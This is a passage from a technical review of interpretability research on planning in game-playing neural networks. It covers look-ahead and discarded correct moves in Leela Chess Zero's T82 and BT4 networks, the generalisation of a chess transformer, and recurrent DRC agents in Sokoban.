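| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
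| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules for moving pieces carried over well to the unfamiliar puzzles, where the network made only four illegal moves. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay in place because it shields its king from attack. A pin is harder to account for than the way a knight moves because it depends on what the opponent could capture next. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, but in many of them the best move may have had nothing to do with the pin, so we can't tell from the four errors how reliably the network handles pins.

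Move quality held up on puzzles and fell elsewhere, though the drop was smaller than it looks in the second column. At the start of a game, several moves are about equally good, so a strong player will often choose a different move from Stockfish. On the boards crowded with knights, White is so far ahead that many moves should win. The illegal moves on those boards are a clearer failure, because Black has only a king and cannot pin White's pieces.

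Full games are a better test of strategy. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network was rated 115 points above the level-2 version in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were nearly the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffling also hurts human opponents, because they rely on familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

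The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of an engine that supports the variant. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and only 31 of 250 as White, even though White still has the usual goal of checkmate and Black has a new one. As Black, the network had the normal set of pieces, and its habit of capturing happened to serve the new goal. Familiar pieces seem to have mattered more than a familiar objective, as one would expect from learned habits. The result is not a fair test of planning toward the new goal, because the input did not indicate that the rules had changed.

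General-purpose language models have had more trouble following the rules. When Pleiss and colleagues placed pieces at random on the board, GPT-5 and other models of its generation made many more illegal moves than in familiar positions, and without extended reasoning they chose moves no better than a random player's. A network trained only on chess evidently learns the rules more generally, though the two studies used different positions.

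These results may not apply to the strongest chess transformers. Mészáros and colleagues' network fully solved only 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, and its Lichess rating of 1550 was about average for the site. Leela's current networks are far stronger and learned from a search's visit counts instead of a single preferred move. They may therefore adapt better to strange boards, or they may have learned more specialised habits that transfer even less.

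## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that the network looks ahead

A chess network's moves alone don't show whether it calculates ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of one of Leela's networks as it solved tactical puzzles in a single forward pass. They found that in many puzzles the network represents a move it will play later and uses it to choose its current move. They call this look-ahead and distinguish it from search, in which a player compares several lines of play.

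Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so a mate in two takes three moves: the one the network has to choose, the opponent's reply and the network's follow-up. In their main example, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

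### One list of numbers for each square

The network, T82, was the strongest version that Leela's developers officially supported when the project began. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it solves puzzles about as well as DeepMind's searchless network. The developers trained it by supervised learning on the results of an earlier Leela model's searches.

T82 keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the board's 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer updates all 64 lists. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of attention weights, and each weight sets how much information moves from one square to another. The whole network has 360 heads and about 1.5 million of these weights.

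The network scores a move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (its target). The score of the knight sacrifice therefore depends on the information that has reached those two squares by the last layer. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network stores future moves in the same way, with information about the mating move on h4 or d4.

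T82 normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play from the current position alone, so they could alter a board without inventing a matching history. The fine-tuned version played just as well.

### 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. To find positions in which rules of thumb would fail, they ran a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights, and discarded every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. T82 had to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that the researchers would know which future line to look for in its activations. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious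 reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all these conditions.

In a post with the same title, Jenner recalls that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy, with often small effects, and that discarding the easy puzzles immediately made the results cleaner. According to the paper, nobody tuned the thresholds on the results, but the decision to filter seems to have followed weak results. Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the network ever looks ahead, but it limits the averages below to hard, forcing positions that the network gets right. Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's playing strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

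The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The main effects are much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the two squares differ, so the averages mostly reflect how the network handles sacrifices.

### The square where the rook will land

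For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut T82's probability for the right move to below 10% but barely changed how the weak network rated that move. Of these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. Such an alteration spoils the combination for a reason that simple rules of thumb tend to miss. In the example, the alteration is on h6, between the rook's target and the black king.

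They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the right move's log odds fell. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 cut the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%.

For comparison, they left out the altered square and the first move's target and took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares. These maximums averaged only 0.55, which would lower a 50% probability to 37%. The altered square dominates in early layers because it is the only difference between the two boards, and the first move's target dominates in late layers because the output reads it directly. Neither reason applies to h4, yet in the example the strongest effect moves from h6 in the early layers to h4 in the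 middle and then to g6 at the end.

The network's value output gave similar results, which is expected because it shares all 15 layers with the policy output. But the effects were not consistent across puzzles. In the podcast interview *38.3* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect. The team could explain away many of those they looked at, though Jenner conceded that readers might not find this convincing.

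### Carrying information back to the first move

Information stored at h4 can help the network choose the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. If every entry were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

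They then set that single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the right move's log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the connection matters in some puzzles, although it made less difference in most. When the first and second moves land on different squares, the other 4,095 entries together matter more than the single entry, so L12H12 may do something else in those positions.

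Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If a rook will land on h4, for instance, rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there, including the king's square.

To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose best lines continue past the third move. In the attention heads for the piece making that move, they blocked information from leaving the move's target square, except to the piece's starting square. The network could still represent the third move but could not use those heads to compute its effects. This cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads on a random square, had little effect. These results suggest that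 the network uses the consequences of a future move as well as the move itself. The heads probably also do simpler things, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's target. It copies the way L12H12 matches squares. If h(y) is the list of activations for square y, and t₁ is the target of the first move, the probe gives each square the score

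(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c,

where U and V are tables of learned weights and c is a learned constant. The dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The probe converts the 64 scores into probabilities, so in the example it takes the activations on g6 and looks for the square whose activations match them best.

On puzzles outside its training set, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Information about the board still passes through a random network, so the comparison suggests that most of the computation that finds the third move happens in T82 rather than in the probe. The 92% figure also depends on the choice of puzzles, because the opponent has one obvious reply and the network is known to find the right continuation after that reply.

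Attempts to edit what the probe reads were inconclusive. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt the network's play, but that other changes of similar size did too. The team had no experiment in which adding a different future move made the network choose a first move to match. T82 therefore only partly passes the second of the five tests set out earlier, because researchers can read a future move from it and disrupt its choice by interfering with the squares involved, but have not made it follow a different plan.

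### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments on T82 to longer lines. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

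Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. In 11223, the opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the player then moves to a different square. In 11233, the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The pattern was the same for the third move's target, with the strongest effect in 112, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122.

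The resemblance between the third and fifth moves suggests that the network uses the same mechanism at different distances. Attention head L12H12 supports this, since it carries information from the fifth move's target to the first move's in type 11223. There would be little reason to expect this regularity if the network had memorised each combination separately. One exception is type 12334, where the head mainly carries information from the third move, although Cruz's rule predicts the fifth.

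Cruz reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. It comes from a separate set of about 2,200 puzzles with looser filters. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe found that square only slightly more often than in a random network. Five moves, which reaches the player's third turn, is a safer estimate of how far the network usefully looks ahead in these puzzles.

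The network also uses different heads for different tactics. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, is more active when it does not. In types 122 and 123, no single head stands out. The L12H12 mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found is therefore one of several, and their sample contained many of the puzzles in which it works best.

### Taking a newer network apart

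These experiments tested squares and heads that the researchers already suspected were important. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down all the main computations in BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers. A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each attention component and each feedforward component (the part of a layer that processes each square separately). Every substitute has 16,384 features but can use only 30 of them on any one square. This method, called sparse decomposition, encourages each feature to stand for something recognisable, such as an opposing knight or a square that a bishop can reach.

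To trace a move, they removed active features one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most. They linked two features if removing the earlier one substantially changed the later one, and they call the result a reasoning pathway. For some components, the substitutes miss up to about 40% of the variation in the original output, so a pathway can leave out important steps.

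Lin and colleagues' main case is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The table shows how the mating move's probability changed when they intervened.

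| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 in three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at twice their normal strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the rook's defence onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

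The rook experiment is the most informative. When Lin and colleagues made the network represent h7 as defended, it became much less likely to put the queen there, as expected if its choice of move depends on what Black could do next. The bishop experiment is harder to interpret. Cutting the links had a modest effect, and subtracting the features at double strength both removes information and pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

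Lin and colleagues attribute the network's mistake to an overemphasis on defence, triggered by the g2 pawn. The pawn clearly matters, since removing its feature raises the probability of the mating move by about 62 percentage points. But the evidence for their explanation is weak, because follow-up edits to the features that supposedly carry the effect changed probabilities by less than 4 points each.

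A program that used the rules to look one move ahead would recognise the checkmate and play it with certainty. In this position, BT4 instead seems to combine evidence for and against the mate, with an irrelevant pawn deciding the outcome. Such mistakes are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of Lichess mates in one. Its accuracy fell to 97.0% for mates in two, 89.0% for three, 77.6% for four and 70.7% for five.

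If a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right, longer mates give the network more chances to fail. After the first move of a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four, so dividing the solve rate for mates in five (70.7%) by the rate for mates in four (77.6%) gives a rough estimate of 91% for how often it finds the first move. The same calculation gives 87% for mates in four, 92% for mates in three and 97% for mates in two. These estimates assume that the remaining mate is as hard as a typical puzzle of its length. If so, the first move does not become steadily harder to find as the mate gets longer, so the network probably finds some of these moves without following the line all the way to checkmate.

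BT4's pathway for the knight sacrifice on g6 agrees better with the earlier work. It contains a cluster of features for a rook attack from h4, and a feature in a late layer carries this information to g6. Lin and colleagues thus found the same flow of information in a different network with a different method, but only in one puzzle.

### The opponent's reply

The knight sacrifice works because Black's pawn has to take the knight, which opens the h-file, so a player calculating the line has to consider Black's reply as well as the rook's move to h4. Yet Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect from patching the second move's target square, even in puzzles where it differed from the first move's. Cruz likewise found no type of puzzle in which a separate target for the second or fourth move played a significant direct role.

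Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The replies in their puzzles are obvious, so the network may need little information about them. Also, if the network loses information about the opponent's best reply, it should rate the first move no lower, and may rate it higher. The second explanation is sound for a network that evaluates moves against the opponent's best reply, because removing that reply can't hurt the player. It also means that a fall in the right move's probability is a poor test of whether the network considers replies.

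Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy in puzzles of type 12345, although the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's fifth. There is some evidence that a network also uses such information, because BT4's choice of move changed when Lin and colleagues altered the black rook's apparent defence of h7. But that edit concerned a capture Black might have available, not a reply within a longer line. A better test would be to edit the reply itself and check whether the network changes its third move to suit.

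### Two lines of play at once

Jenner and colleagues tested only a single best line in each puzzle, so their published results do not show that T82 searches. Jenner described one unpublished experiment to Filan. In a few puzzles with two winning first moves, interfering with either move alone left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both sharply lowered it. A network that takes the better of two options should behave this way, but the team did not find a way to repeat the test across many puzzles.

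Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for such cases. The network had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves and predict how each line would continue with high confidence. Cruz also excluded checkmates, because the network seems to handle them differently, and required the first and third moves of both lines to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles qualified.

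For two lines, A and B, patching the target of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the target of B's third move also often raised the probability of A's first move. T82 therefore appears to use information about the later moves of two different lines in the same forward pass. The samples are small, however, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four types for which Cruz shows results.

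This can happen even if the network does not compare the lines internally, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If A and B each have 50% and patching lowers B's raw score by 1, A rises to 73%. L12H12 also seems to handle the lines separately, as it carries information from A's third move to A's first and from B's third to B's first. Cruz found some mixing between lines in hand-made positions with two different mates in two, but T82 did not always play either mate in those positions.

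Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features out of each 100. It was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves used the same piece. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

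Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. Some of the separation between pathways follows from the network's design, because the output scores each move using the squares where it starts and ends. Even a network that relied entirely on rules of thumb would have to score every move. Separate pathways alone are therefore weak evidence of search.

They are not evidence against it either. An ordinary search program can also evaluate each move separately and compare only the final scores. In the queen example from the first section, a network could follow the capture and the retreat independently, score each, and favour the move with the higher score. That would satisfy Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search, provided that each score came from evaluating where its line leads. Cruz's results make this plausible for T82, since changing a later move in one line affects the choice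 between the two. But nobody has shown that the scores generally depend on the predicted outcomes of the lines, which is the evidence still missing for the fourth test, internal search.

### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post accepted the measurements but proposed another explanation. The network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, its escape to g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can block the check from h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would also need to know whether h4 is available, so damaging the information on h4 would hurt its play just as much. The commenter argued that it would be recognising a multi-move pattern, and would fail if a crucial exception had never appeared in its training.

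Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum. A network could learn the exception for one square, for every rook check along the h-file, for rook checks anywhere, or for checks by any piece. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of this continuum because the same attention heads help it consider future moves in many different positions. The piece-movement heads support this answer, as does Cruz's later finding that L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different distances. These findings are evidence against the network memorising a separate pattern for every combination, but a set of fairly general patterns could still explain them. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

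The commenter suggested an experiment that might distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but would remove one tactical theme from the checkmate examples only. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the final position should still recognise mates with that theme, while one that matches patterns should not. Jenner pointed out that the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions share. If both came from simple outputs on top of the same layers, even a pattern-matching network might recognise the omitted mates.

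The dispute would be easier to settle if anyone knew the network's algorithm. In the knight sacrifice, the network might work backward from a possible mate on h4 to a way of opening the file, or forward from the knight move to what follows. The flow of information from h4 to g6 is compatible with both. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements look-ahead, and the heads they identified account for only part of it. It is also unclear how often the network depends on look-ahead. Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent but often makes no difference, because rules of thumb are already enough to select the move.

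Jenner also doubts that the network explicitly represents winning as its objective, and Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it explicitly represents its objective. Any search inside the network would probably be specific to chess and contain a lot of chess knowledge, and nobody could simply give it a different goal. The experiments could not show whether the network chose moves to win or to meet some other objective that usually leads to the same moves.

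## Leela Chess Zero: correct moves found and then discarded

Jenner suspected that look-ahead often makes no difference in T82 because rules of thumb already select the right move. But in some positions, the network seems to find the right move and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied T82 on thousands of puzzles in which the solution is the top choice partway through the forward pass but not in the output. The latest version of their paper is titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

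### A move choice from every layer

T82 normally outputs move probabilities only after its last layer. To get them from an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the later layers' contributions, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and fed the result to the usual policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, adds no trained parts, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to find the move itself.

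They then treated the policy from each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, as a separate player and held a tournament with 400 games between each pair.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 4 | 908 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2,268 |

The last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points. This rise begins in the layer that contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information about a future move back to the current one. This fits the look-ahead evidence, but the largest gain, 598 points, comes two layers later.

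A layer's top move is not the network's decision. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes the logit lens for language models, warns that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer. In T82, a layer's ranking of the moves is nearly unrelated to the final ranking until about layer 12.

### Puzzles solved partway through

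In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The capture's probability is 46% after layer 0, 60% after layer 11 and 88% after layer 12. It then drops to 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output, where the top choice is a queen retreat to c8. After that retreat, Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns behind.

The 46% after layer 0 probably reflects little calculation, because three other queen captures, all losing, together had 52%. By layer 12 those three had only 6% between them, so the network had distinguished the sound sacrifice from the unsound ones.

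Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them from Lichess, using filters like those in the earlier look-ahead study. They kept only puzzles in which T82 gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves, so that it could continue correctly once the first move was played. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The solution almost always starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases T82 plays a quiet move instead.

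The label "forgotten" overstates what the network had found in some cases. A puzzle qualifies if the solution ranks first at any earlier layer, and a layer that simply ranks captures highly will sometimes be right by luck. The clearest cases of a late reversal are the 43.7% of puzzles in which the solution still ranked first after layer 13.

T82's value output usually conflicts with its policy on these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues evaluated the positions after the two moves, the value output rated the solution higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But this comparison uses a separate forward pass for each resulting position. In the original puzzle position, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the solution is played.

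Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The value output suggests that this conclusion is too strong. That output is trained on the results of games in which a search chooses the moves, and a search would find nearly all of these solutions, so an accurate estimate would be much higher than 21.6%. In the forward pass that rejects the sacrifice, the network has information about the winning line but does not evaluate the position as won.

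### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To find out whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main experiments from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the solution's log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did. A probe found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, cutting L12H12's connection between the third move and the first reduced the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead behaved the same way, and the other two had no visible effect.

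Look-ahead still favors the correct move in many of these positions, but it may not be why that move ranked first in the middle of the network. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles where the third move's square mattered and the solution was still the top choice after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. When they also cut the matching connection in a head in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because the information can take other routes. Even so, a general bias toward forcing moves could have produced the intermediate solution in many of the puzzles.

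### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe moves, which is sensible in most positions but wrong when the winning move is a sacrifice. To measure this, they used scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score that its policy would bring about,

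Σ_m π(m) × (score after move m − score before),

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Take the report's opening example, in which White's queen can either capture a pawn or retreat, and suppose the capture lowers White's king safety by 30 centipawns and the retreat raises it by 10. A policy that captures 70% of the time has an average change of 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 10 = −18, and one that retreats 90% of the time has +6.

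Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so Sandmann and colleagues also changed the preference directly. They calculated which direction in T82's activations increases a given preference, then added or subtracted it on all 64 squares, a method called steering. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, just before the final layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered T82 solved 519 that it normally fails and failed 129 that it normally solves, which raised its solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. It also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting. Steering with random directions helped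 far less.

However, steering also solved some puzzles that no layer had solved. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these and 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Together with the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply that no layer had solved about 700 of the 10,000 puzzles and that about 450 were forgotten. Nearly half of the gains therefore came from puzzles that no layer had solved.

Steering may simply help by making the network play more captures, checks and sacrifices, which are often correct in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how closely each of Stockfish's features tracks such moves. Features that track them more closely steered somewhat better, but three of the four safety-related features worked better than this relationship predicts. Steering as early as layer 2 worked nearly as well, and about three quarters of its benefit for forgotten puzzles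 appeared in the final layer. This is good evidence that many solutions are lost in the final layer.

It is weaker evidence that the network has too strong a preference for safety overall. A network can improve at puzzles while getting worse at ordinary play, as happened with the one Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements the preference. Stockfish's features are only proxies for whatever T82 represents, and they measure a move's immediate effects. Forgotten puzzles appear in several Leela networks, but the look-ahead and steering experiments cover only T82. The cause could also lie partly in the design of Leela's transformers, which rescale their activations after each component, whereas most modern language models rescale them before.

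### The same puzzles with explicit search

The search that T82's policy learned to imitate usually favors the sacrifices, so imitation probably doesn't explain why the policy rejects them. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the settings that had generated T82's training data. The solution received an average of 93.1% of the search's visits and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. T82's own policy gave the solution a median probability of 15.9%.

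They also compared each policy with the search by cross-entropy, the measure that training reduces.

| Cross-entropy with the search (lower is closer) | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Normal output | 2.223 | 0.523 |

On forgotten puzzles, the final layer makes the policy match the search less closely. Sandmann and colleagues therefore attribute the error to the network rather than the training objective, which would have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training, though they probably never did.

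But training minimises the average loss. The final layer lowers the cross-entropy on solved puzzles by about as much as it raises it on forgotten ones, and there are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles, so the average over both sets falls by about 0.23. Training can therefore preserve a layer that discards thousands of correct moves, unless the network can learn to tell the two kinds of position apart.

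The full engine recovers the discarded moves when it searches. The table shows how often it plays the solution in forgotten puzzles, first with T82's normal policy and then with the policy read after layer 13. Both versions use the normal value output.

| Search budget (positions) | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
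| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds with the same network because the value output usually rates the position after the sacrifice highly, so the search explores the move even if the policy gave it a low probability. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search missed the solution, the value output wrongly rated the position after the correct move as lost. The value estimate can therefore correct the policy during search, but without search the policy has to get the move right in one pass.

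### Planning as one influence among several

Finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its move. In a forgotten puzzle, a probe may read the rook move that would follow a sacrifice even though the network never plays the sacrifice, so the probe has found only a possible line of play. This alone doesn't count against planning, because any player who compares lines will represent some that it rejects.

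An explicit search drops a move because the positions it leads to have low values, but T82 drops sacrifices that lead to positions its own value output rates highly. By that measure, T82 fails the third test, evaluation of plans, in these puzzles. The late layers may still evaluate consequences, such as an exposed king, but give too much weight to immediate ones. Stockfish's features can't distinguish this short-sighted evaluation from a habit of caution, because both would affect the features in the same way.

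Carlsmith's later essay requires that planning actually produce the behaviour in question. If look-ahead is one influence among several, T82 may meet this condition in one position and fail it in the next. Sacrifices are a demanding test because the immediate loss weighs against the later gain. T82 plays many sacrifices that a weaker network rejects, so its look-ahead has some effect, but an observer who assumed that it always chooses moves for their outcomes would be wrong in thousands of puzzles. Conversely, a network that fails to act on its look-ahead may still be able to look ahead, since adding one fixed set of numbers to T82's activations recovers most of the lost moves.

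Choosing a familiar move over a better one does not show that a player cannot plan, since human players do it too. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 novices a problem with a familiar good move and a less familiar better one. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. T82 does worse in forgotten puzzles. It puts about 74% of its probability on moves that Stockfish rates as level or worse, although a win is available. But the players had up to three minutes per problem, so it is fairer to compare them with the engine when it uses search.

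People under time pressure resemble the raw policy more closely. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants 600 milliseconds to choose between two keys. Participants picked the better-paying key less often when it conflicted with a practised sequence. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people who had learned a new response fell back on the old one when they had little time to prepare, but not when they had longer.

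The comparison with humans shows that a system can be a planner even if its look-ahead is sometimes overridden, but not that T82 is one. The people in these studies could use extra time to correct a habit, whereas T82 has no extra time within a forward pass. Its preference for safety also has the greatest effect at the end of the pass, after the look-ahead, so the correction has to come from the search program outside the network.

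## Sokoban agents that play better with extra time

Unlike T82, a recurrent network can keep processing a situation that has not changed. Researchers at DeepMind tested whether extra time improves such a network's decisions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single hasty move can make a level impossible to finish.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor squares and must push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square on the far side is free, and the player can never pull. A box in a corner is stuck for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Two boxes side by side against a wall are also stuck, because neither can move away from the wall and each blocks the other from sliding along it.

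A simple rule could avoid corners, but other mistakes depend on the order of moves several pushes later. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with puzzle size. The proof concerns boards of unlimited size, but the experiments below mostly use 10×10 boards with four boxes and a solid outer wall, and the median solution on the training levels takes about 30 moves.

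### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent layer with a memory and learned gates that control what it keeps, adds and outputs. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid and updates each square from the squares around it, using the same weights for every square.

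The standard version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each action. If s is the memory, i is the encoded picture of the board and f is one run through the stack, then

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t)).

From the result, the network computes a probability for each move and a value estimate. The next step starts from the memory s(t).

The agent learns only from reward: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and a small penalty for every step. An action becomes more probable if the rewards that follow it exceed the value estimate. The agent is model-free and has no search program to run or imitate, so any planning it does can't have been distilled from a planner, as Leela's could have been.

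The design still gives the network some help, because a memory with one location for each square of the board suits a puzzle about moving between neighbouring squares. When Guez and colleagues used ordinary LSTM layers without the grid, the agent solved 74% of test levels instead of 99%.

### Results against agents built to plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly, and preferred to test for three effects of planning: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. Their standard is looser than Carlsmith's, which also depends on what happens inside the system.

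The table shows the share of new Sokoban levels that each agent solved after 20 million and 1 billion steps of training.

| Agent | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep feedforward network | 14% | 96% |
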